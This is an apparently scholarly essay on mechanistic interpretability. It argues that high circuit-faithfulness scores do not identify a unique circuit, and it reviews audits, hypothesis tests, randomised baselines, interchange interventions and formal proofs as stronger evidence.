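When several circuits tie for the best score, the score cannot identify any one of them. The word "faithfulness" makes it easy to conclude the opposite, by an argument with three steps:

1. The circuit is faithful.
2. Faithfulness is a condition under which researchers can identify causal structure.
3. Therefore, researchers have identified the circuit.

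Both premises have respectable support. For step 1, the IOI circuit is reported to recover 87% of the logit difference. For step 2, the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that recovering causal structure perfectly from data "critically relies on the concept of faithfulness".

But "faithfulness" means different things in the two steps. In step 1 it means circuit faithfulness, which *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes as a metric. It measures what a subgraph outputs when researchers ablate everything else. In step 2 it means causal faithfulness, a relation between the distribution of an undisturbed system and its true causal graph. Neither implies the other, so the conclusion does not follow.

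This argument is a reconstruction, and no published paper appears to state it. It is meant to show how a reader of both literatures could go wrong, not to criticize any particular researcher.

The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* uses both meanings of "faithful" without separating them. It scores circuits for "counterfactual faithfulness" by swapping activations between two runs, and later claims that no "faithful DAG" exists for a network's activations. However, it does not conclude that a good score identifies a circuit. In its toy network, one set of nodes scored best, but different choices of edges among those nodes tied, and the post treats the tie as a failure of identification.

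Other terms add to the risk. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses "causal faithfulness" for whether a model's components mediate its behaviour, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also uses it in an interpretability sense. "Minimality" also has two meanings. *Shaking the causal tree* (2022) includes the result that a distribution satisfying the Markov condition and causal faithfulness also satisfies causal minimality, meaning that no variable is independent of one of its parents given its other parents. Someone who applied this result to circuits would wrongly conclude that a faithful circuit has no unnecessary components. The whole network is a counterexample because it scores 100% on faithfulness with all its unnecessary components included.

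### What causal faithfulness would leave open

We could try to repair the argument by changing step 1 to a claim about causal faithfulness too, so that it reads "The distribution of the network's activations is faithful to its computation graph." This is false for most networks, because the input fixes every activation. Where it is true, as in the noisy 2A + 3B network, researchers also need the Markov condition and causal sufficiency. Even then, they can identify only a Markov equivalence class, which contained three DAGs for that network.

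The class also covers only the variables that researchers chose in advance. Independence tests on attention heads produce a graph of those heads, but they cannot show whether heads, neurons or combinations of neurons are the right units to study. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* raises this problem for language models, whose meaningful units are unknown and may be spread across many components.

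Even a perfect result would give circuit researchers only the graph of the whole network, which they already have, and not the part that carries out a task.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

A similar shift in meaning can happen within interpretability. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the looser sense of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed, which concerns a model's "true reasoning process". A circuit score, however, compares only outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore separates behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also concerns the steps that produce them. A researcher who calls a circuit "faithful" because of its score may lead readers to assume that it has explanatory faithfulness.

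A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates the difference with a network that computes absolute values. One neuron passes on positive inputs, another passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed, and the output is their sum. A list of memorised answers could give the same outputs on a limited set of inputs without doing either step. A circuit can't add such a list to the network, but it can still work in a way the network normally doesn't. In the earlier network with H, the circuit {B, H} gives the right output through a signal that H never carries in normal operation.

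*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which it calls mechanistic faithfulness. The output must stay the same when researchers ablate any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts, fully or partly, and not just when they ablate all of them together. There are too many combinations to check each one, so the method samples some at random and searches for others that change the output the most.

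A comparable rule for circuits would detect the two cancelling edges in the 2·3 − 6 network, because ablating one without the other changes the output. It would still accept circuit {A} in the OR network, where the output stays correct no matter how much of B remains. So even this stricter faithfulness does not guarantee a unique circuit.

### Validation in place of identification

A more common mistake needs no confusion over words. A researcher reports a good score and treats it as if it ruled out other circuits. Lin and Liu call this "validation metric substitution". A validation metric records what changed when researchers intervened, whereas an identification argument explains why that change singles out one mechanism. For activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, Lin and Liu list three assumptions that such an argument needs:

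- the circuit contains every causal pathway for the task;
- patching does not activate parallel pathways that are normally dormant;
- the metric captures the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain.

A high score does not establish any of them.

Adding more validation checks may not help either. Besides his removal test and his comparison with random circuits, Khadka checks whether a circuit contains the components that earlier researchers found by hand. He writes that recovering them "shows the circuit captures the real mechanism". In the earlier network Y = A + B − D, all three units copy the input. If we add many units that do nothing, circuits {A} and {B} both still reproduce the output, removing either one reduces the output to zero, and a randomly chosen unit almost always fails to reproduce it. Whether {A} or {B} contains the known components depends on which one an earlier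 paper happened to publish.

Scores can also be unreliable for the more modest task of choosing between candidate circuits. In one pool of circuits from a single discovery method, Geng and colleagues found that the worse circuit had the better score in 24.4% of pairs when the test used activations from other prompts, and in 46.2% when it used averages.

Some researchers already avoid the mistake. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) states that its statistical test establishes neither minimality nor uniqueness. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that activation patching made good scores easier to get, but calls the resulting circuits "qualitatively unsatisfying". It uses mean ablation instead, which gave more complete circuits.

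### Lin and Liu's audit

To see whether published papers make this substitution, Lin and Liu audited ten papers on four kinds of research. One kind was circuit discovery. The others were causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to a simpler causal model, probing, which trains classifiers to read information from activations, and sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at once. A single coder assessed each paper:

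| | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| States its identification assumptions in a dedicated section ("partly" means it discusses some elsewhere) | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Includes a test that could show the causal claim to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Uses a validation metric in place of an identification argument | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that distinguished validation from identification both studied how validation goes wrong. In one, Makelov and colleagues patched the direction in a network's activations that seemed to represent a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. Activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect, so the result did not show which direction the model uses.

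The IOI paper is among the five that Lin and Liu judged to make the substitution. Their other objection, that Wang and colleagues never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways, seems too harsh. Wang and colleagues based their completeness criterion on an example with two parallel circuits, and reported sets of heads for which their own circuit failed it. But they did not state the assumptions under which their evidence would identify the circuit.

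Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, using two independent coders. Neither coder found a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of the papers. The number of papers that used a validation metric as a substitute was 19 using the more lenient judgement wherever the coders disagreed, and 26 using the stricter one.

The extension is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They could not see a section in the body of a paper, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. Their agreement was also low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether papers disclosed assumptions and 0.43 for substitution. When another coder repeated the work, agreement with the earlier results on disclosure was only 0.08.

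Lin and Liu chose both samples by hand and say that the counts cannot show how common the problem is across the field. The first audit, whose coder searched the main text, is still reasonable evidence that the problem occurs in prominent papers.

### The pilot study of claim language

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, dated 2021 to 2026, with the evidence behind them. They placed each claim twice on the ranking of observations, interventions and counterfactuals, once for its method and once for its wording. For example, they placed "correlates with" at the first level, "mediates" at the second, and "encodes" and "the circuit" at the third. A paper that patches activations and then describes "the circuit" for a task therefore has a gap of one level between its method and its wording.

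Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main annotations with human oversight. Leaving out one claim that had no empirical method, the results were:

| Gap between wording and method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% |

Overall, 53.5% of claims had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was highest in the 16 papers on circuit discovery, where it averaged 64% per paper.

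Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt, then repeated the classifications. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and set a target of 0.6 in advance. The models reached 0.66 for methods but only 0.56 for wording. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, and Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% this time. Models trained on similar text may also share mistakes. People checked 43 of the original annotations against the papers and found no errors in 84%.

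The result also depends on how the researchers interpret ordinary phrases. The rate falls to 47% if they don't count the 12 claims whose gap rests only on the word "the" or a conventional verb. Their codebook places "encodes" at the highest level, but their checklist for authors places "X encodes Y" at the lowest. A probing paper that uses the word would have a gap of two levels under the codebook and no gap under the checklist.

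The gap score is also an imperfect measure of mistakes about identification. The codebook scores a move from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as a gap between levels. Joshi and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that this move is not a problem of levels, because evidence of the right kind can still fit several circuits.

The study did not lower a claim's level for hedges such as "may encode", so it measures what a reader could take from a claim rather than what the writer meant. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The study is better evidence that the field has no settled vocabulary for causal claims than that half of the field's claims are exaggerated.

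### Defences of current usage

One defence is that "identify" often just means "find", as it most naturally does when *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes benchmarks that evaluate how well discovery methods "identify causally important model components". Similarly, "the circuit" may just be a convenient name for the circuit that the researchers found. Read this way, "we identified a circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference under mean ablation" is a correct report of a discovery. But this reading can't justify a claim to have found the real mechanism, or the only one.

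A more substantial reply is that circuit researchers have advantages most causal researchers lack. Mueller describes a neural network as a complete causal graph that fully explains how any input becomes an output. No hidden common causes can distort the results, and researchers can set any activation directly. Mazaheri and colleagues show that interventions can recover a causal graph even when effects cancel, so circuit researchers do not need causal faithfulness to recover one.

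This reply supports claims about effects. If researchers ablate a head and the logit difference falls, the ablation caused the fall, and only sampling error limits what they can conclude about similar prompts. But the reply does not support the claim that a set of components with measured effects is the whole mechanism.

Mueller shows what such a set can miss. An earlier study had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small Pythia model. The circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it included no inputs to that feature, so it was unclear how the model computed it. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. The first search had missed these features because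 it looked for effects on the output, and a component can affect an intermediate step without measurably changing the output.

Finally, a circuit may be useful even if it is not unique. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic approach, proposed by Neel Nanda and others in 2025, that judges interpretability by success on practical tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Researchers have succeeded at such tasks without proving identification. For example, they have made models refuse requests by adding vectors to their activations and taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from a chess-playing network.

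Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task may not carry over to another. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of input. This objection is good when a circuit is used in untested conditions, but weaker when researchers can test the intended use directly. In the OR network, someone who wants a smaller network with the same outputs can use circuit {A} and check that it works. But removing A would not switch the behaviour off, because B would still produce it. Usefulness therefore supports a claim only about the use that researchers tested.

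It also offers little protection when others must rely on the explanation as a description of the model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines explanations that developers might file with a regulator. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis, traces their effects on the regulatory statement, and concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to this variation. A regulator who receives only one analysis would not know that another reasonable one could have led to a different statement.

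## Evidence that would support a stronger claim

Testing under more interventions can distinguish some circuits that otherwise perform equally well. In the OR network, where units A and B both copy the input X, circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the network's output in normal runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes them by setting one unit at a time to a fixed value, both in the network and in the circuit. If the unit lies outside the circuit, the change affects only the network, because ablation already holds that unit at zero when the circuit is run. The table gives the outputs for X = 0 and X = 1.

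| Intervention | Full network | {A, B} | {A} | {B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set A to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Setting A to 1 rules out {B}, because {B} still outputs 0 when X is 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out {A}, so only {A, B} matches the network in every row. Setting the units to 0 instead, which amounts to Wang and colleagues' completeness test, would also leave only {A, B}.

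### What more interventions can settle

A query is a question about the network's output, either in a normal run or under a stated intervention. Let Z(Q) be the set of candidate circuits that give exactly the network's output for every query in Q. Then

if Q ⊆ Q′, then Z(Q′) ⊆ Z(Q),

because a circuit that is right about every query in the larger set is also right about every query in the smaller one. Adding queries can therefore only shrink the set of exact circuits, and removing queries can only enlarge it. Researchers cannot make a circuit unique by testing it less.

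The result is useful only when at least one candidate is exact. If none is and researchers instead pick the circuit with the lowest average error, a new query can create a tie. For example, suppose one circuit has errors of 0.1 and 0.3 on two queries and another has 0.2 on both. The first circuit is better on the first query alone, but adding the second query makes their averages equal. Setting a maximum error for each query avoids this, because adding queries can then only shrink the set of circuits that stay within the limits.

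Averages can also hide errors on the queries that matter. Suppose 96% of the test runs on the OR network are normal, and the remaining 4% are split equally among setting A to 0, A to 1, B to 0, and B to 1. Circuit {B} is then wrong in only 1% of runs.

More interventions can also leave a larger circuit than the researcher wanted. In the earlier network Y = A + H, with H = B − D, the units B and D cancel in every normal run, so Y equals A. But setting B to 1 when X is 0 changes the network's output without changing the output of circuit {A}. If researchers set each unit in turn, only a circuit containing the whole network matches the full network's output every time. That is the right circuit for predicting what happens when B fails, but the wrong one for explaining how the network normally gets its output. In a large network, many components can affect the output a little, so a long enough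 list of interventions might rule out every circuit much smaller than the full model.

Nobody knows in advance which interventions would be enough for a large network. Even a simple gate can require many. If ten units copy X and feed an OR gate, and researchers test only by setting units to 0, a circuit with nine of the units matches the network until they remove all nine at once. Setting single units to 1 would expose the missing unit immediately, but the same test would not work for an AND gate. Researchers can try every combination of settings for ten two-valued units, but not for GPT-2, where some backup heads respond only when particular other heads are missing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding a sufficient set of interventions as an open problem.

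### Hypothesis tests

Researchers can still test whether a circuit has properties that the right circuit should have. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three ideals into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to have the higher score, within 10 percentage points of 50%.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the scores of the remaining network are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
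- **Minimality:** removing any edge matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and then remove edges from those paths.

They applied the tests to four published circuits. The circuit for copying repeated text passed independence and minimality, and the one for documenting Python functions passed minimality. Both come from very small transformers. The two GPT-2 circuits, for IOI and for comparing years, passed none of the three tests. The year circuit failed minimality substantially, since it could lose about half of its edges without becoming less faithful. The IOI circuit could lose about a fifth.

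Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass means only that the test detected no difference, and the researchers did not measure how often it would miss a real one. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences. The earlier circuit that scored 8 and 0 on two prompts where the model scored 4 on both would pass, because it scores higher than the model on exactly half the prompts.

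The paper's more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, so their scores are not due to chance. A second comparison measured the damage from removing each circuit. When the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, ablating the entire model unexpectedly did less damage than ablating only the IOI circuit or only the year circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. The researchers conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

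In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later used the comparison with random circuits to check their discovery method. Their IOI circuit contained 0.4% of the model's nodes, yet it was more faithful than 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of the nodes. The abstract describes the circuits as "80% more faithful than random circuits", but the 80% is the share of random circuits they beat, not a difference in score.

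Hsu and colleagues repeated the random sampling ten times. If that means ten random circuits of each size, even beating all ten would be modest evidence, because a circuit that beats only 80% of random circuits has about an 11% chance of beating all ten. They also tested the most faithful circuits their method had produced, but did not select the random circuits for faithfulness.

None of these tests can give a reason to prefer one circuit over another when both have the ideal properties, as {A} and {B} do in the earlier network Y = A + B − D.

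### Comparison with randomised networks

A circuit can beat random circuits just because a powerful search found it. To check for this, researchers can run the same search on networks with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this comparison for interpretability methods in general. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

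If researchers run the method on n randomised networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (n + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applies the test to probes. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies. The randomised copies did well because the words themselves carry some of the information, which survives random processing.

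A randomised GPT-2 cannot do the IOI task, so to apply the test to circuits, researchers must also choose whether to search for a circuit that gives the right names or one that reproduces the randomised model's own meaningless output. Searching for the right names would show whether the search can build a working circuit out of arbitrary parts, which was a concern about the three-edge circuit in GPT-2. Searching for the meaningless output would show whether a high circuit faithfulness score is easy to get in any network of that size. Neither search would show which of several circuits in the trained model is the right one, since an OR network that scores higher than every randomised copy still has two sufficient pathways.

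### Interchange interventions

The tests so far examine outputs, while interchange interventions can test a proposed intermediate step. Suppose a researcher claims that a network adds three numbers by first storing the sum of the first two in unit U. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but sets U to the value it has when the input is 4, 5, 6. If the claim is right, U now represents 9 instead of 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the prediction.

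In the OR network, IIA distinguishes circuit {A, B} from circuits {A} and {B}. There are four ways to choose the two inputs and two choices of which unit to exchange, which makes eight tests. Circuit {A, B} predicts the network's output in all eight, while {A} and {B} each predict it in six.

However, a high IIA for one explanation does not rule out a high IIA for another. Two different algorithms each matched Méloux and colleagues' XOR network perfectly. IIA also depends on which part of the network researchers exchange. They often exchange only one direction in a layer's activations, because a feature may be spread over many neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such an exchange can produce the expected output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

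A layer with two activations is enough to show the effect. Let the first activation be 1 on prompt P and −1 on prompt R, and the second be 0 on both. Later parts of the network read only the second activation, so this layer gives them no information about which prompt is running. Exchanging the whole layer between the prompts would change nothing. Now exchange only the part that lies along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

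new activation on R = old activation on R + (p<sub>P</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>)·v.

Here p<sub>P</sub> and p<sub>R</sub> measure how far each prompt's activation extends along v. They equal 1/√2 and −1/√2, respectively, so the new activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate changes from 0 to 1, a value it takes on neither prompt, and the output can change as if the layer had carried the information.

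Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the IOI task. Gradient descent picked out a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing. The mathematics would be the same if the layer really did contain two signals that cancel, like B and D above. But Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate, and they find it implausible that the model stores a cancelling pair in each.

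The same paper also reports a success in the IOI task. The researchers found a direction for position information, supported by its effect on the output and by further experiments on how the model uses it. They judge that directions in the running total that all components add to are less prone to the illusion than directions inside MLP layers.

An optimiser can reach a high IIA even more easily when it can choose from a wider range of mappings. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods for mapping algorithms onto networks can, in general, produce explanations for networks with random weights. Researchers who report a high IIA should therefore state how they restricted the mapping and give the IIA that the same search reaches on randomised networks.

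### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can also check their methods on networks they built to contain a known circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* used two transformers compiled from short programs. One computes the share of "x" letters, as in Miller and colleagues' study, and the other reverses a sequence. The known circuits fitted the three ideals well, so the GPT-2 circuits did not do poorly simply because the tests were impossible to pass.

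This evidence shows that the tests can accept a correct circuit, but not that they reject incorrect ones. Compiled networks are also an easy test if they lack the redundancy and cancellation that make trained networks difficult. Networks built to contain two sufficient pathways, or two signals that cancel, would be a harder test.

### Proofs over ranges of inputs

All of these tests use a finite sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's output across a continuous range of inputs. They join a copy of the circuit to the network so that both receive the same input, then use verification software to prove the bound.

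One study compared circuits checked over a whole range of inputs with circuits that a standard search had checked only on sampled inputs. The networks classify small images or process runway images, and the range was a small neighbourhood around each image.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the range | Average size, sampled and proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
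| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second each. Most failed on some input very close to ones where they had worked, and the proved circuits were only slightly larger.

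A second guarantee covers the ablation values, requiring the circuit to stay within the tolerance whenever the missing components take values they could have on any input in the range. Only 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard. It would also rule out {A} as a circuit for the OR network, because {A} fails when B is 1 and X is 0.

Proving that a circuit meets both guarantees does not prove that it is unique. In Y = A + B − D, all three units have the same value on any single input, so {A} and {B} each meet both guarantees, and no smaller circuit does. These two circuits are ruled out only if the replacement values for different units can come from different inputs, and then only the whole network meets both guarantees.

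One theorem by Hadad and colleagues assumes that values from different inputs can be combined freely. Under this assumption, a circuit that meets both guarantees still meets them when components are added, provided the range for the ablation values includes the range for the inputs. Removing components one at a time then produces a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without losing a guarantee. Current verification software cannot handle the largest models, so these guarantees are not yet available for the language models that most circuit researchers study.

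### What to report

Since no test establishes uniqueness by itself, readers need to know which alternatives a paper has ruled out. Lin and Liu propose disclosure rules modelled on economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect usually state the assumptions that support it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a similar proposal that also covers the candidate explanations. Together, they would have a paper do the following, shown here for the OR network:

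1. State the claim and whether it is causal. ("Units A and B both carry the input to the output.")
2. List the candidates. ("The four circuits over A and B, with missing units at zero.")
3. List the interventions and the measure of error. ("We set each unit to 0 and to 1, and counted wrong outputs.")
4. Number the assumptions and give the evidence for each. ("No other unit carries the input. We checked the weights.")
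5. Stress at least one assumption, and explain what would change if it failed. ("With missing units at 1 instead of zero, the same circuit survives.")
6. Report every candidate that survives. ("Only {A, B}.")

For step 5, Lin and Liu want each core assumption to have a direct test, an analysis of how the conclusions would change, or a statement of what finding would count against it. The candidate list in step 2 is also an assumption. A researcher who considered only {A} and the empty circuit could truthfully report that {A} was the only candidate that matched the OR network in normal runs.

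Step 6 is difficult for a large model because nobody can list all the surviving circuits. Researchers can still run a search many times and report which edges appear every time. For example, the edges common to all of Chen and colleagues' ACDC circuits are better supported than any one of those circuits, although a different method might not return them.

### Cost and the need for uniqueness

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most of its checks need no retraining, that some need only one run of the network, and that 20 randomised networks are enough for a significance test. For probes, this convincingly answers the obvious objection that the checks take too much computation. For circuits, the time required depends on the search method, because each randomised network needs its own search. Hsu and colleagues report that ACDC often takes hours to find a circuit, while their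 method takes seconds. Twenty extra searches could therefore take days with ACDC and minutes with their method.

Disclosure rules may also produce boilerplate. Lin and Liu accept this risk and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that a result could contradict. Their rules apply only to papers that make causal claims, so a purely descriptive paper would not need the extra section. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses.

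Uniqueness often doesn't matter, because a claim that holds for every surviving circuit is safe whichever of them is right. Similarly, when causal discovery returns an equivalence class, researchers can rely on whatever its graphs agree about. If every surviving circuit for a task contains a particular head, researchers can say that no candidate without it passed their tests.

Uniqueness matters when the surviving circuits lead to different conclusions about something someone intends to rely on. In the OR network, for example, {A} and {B} give opposite predictions about whether removing A will stop the behaviour.

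### One claim at four strengths

"We identified the circuit for this task" could mean several things. The table lists four versions of this claim for the IOI circuit, from weakest to strongest, each adding to the one before.

| Strength | Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the output | "With the other attention heads mean-ablated, this circuit keeps 87% of the model's average logit difference on our prompts." | The score, along with the prompts, metric and ablation method |
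| Beats random circuits | "It is also more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of the stated size." | A random sample of circuits and a significance test |
| Survives stated interventions | "It also responds as the model does when we remove any of the listed sets of heads from both." | The result for every listed set, including the worst |
| Unique within a stated class | "No other circuit among the listed candidates passes all these tests." | An exhaustive search, or a proof that excludes the others |

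Wang and colleagues' results support the first claim, as long as readers are also told that the MLP layers ran normally. The second claim needs little data, because beating all 29 of 29 random circuits is already a significant result at the 5% level. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* used 100 random circuits and supports the claim for the IOI circuit under its ablation and metric.

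Whether the third claim holds depends on which sets are on the list. Wang and colleagues' completeness results support it for random sets and whole classes of heads, but it fails for the sets found by their targeted search, and a paper that made the claim would have to report those sets too.

Nobody has shown the fourth claim for the IOI circuit. GPT-2 small's attention heads form 2<sup>144</sup> possible sets, far too many to test. The candidates would also need a size limit or a version of minimality to exclude the whole network. Restricting them to subsets of the 26 heads in the published circuit would leave about 67 million, which someone could conceivably test. But showing that a circuit is unique among those subsets would not rule out circuits that use any of the other 118 heads.
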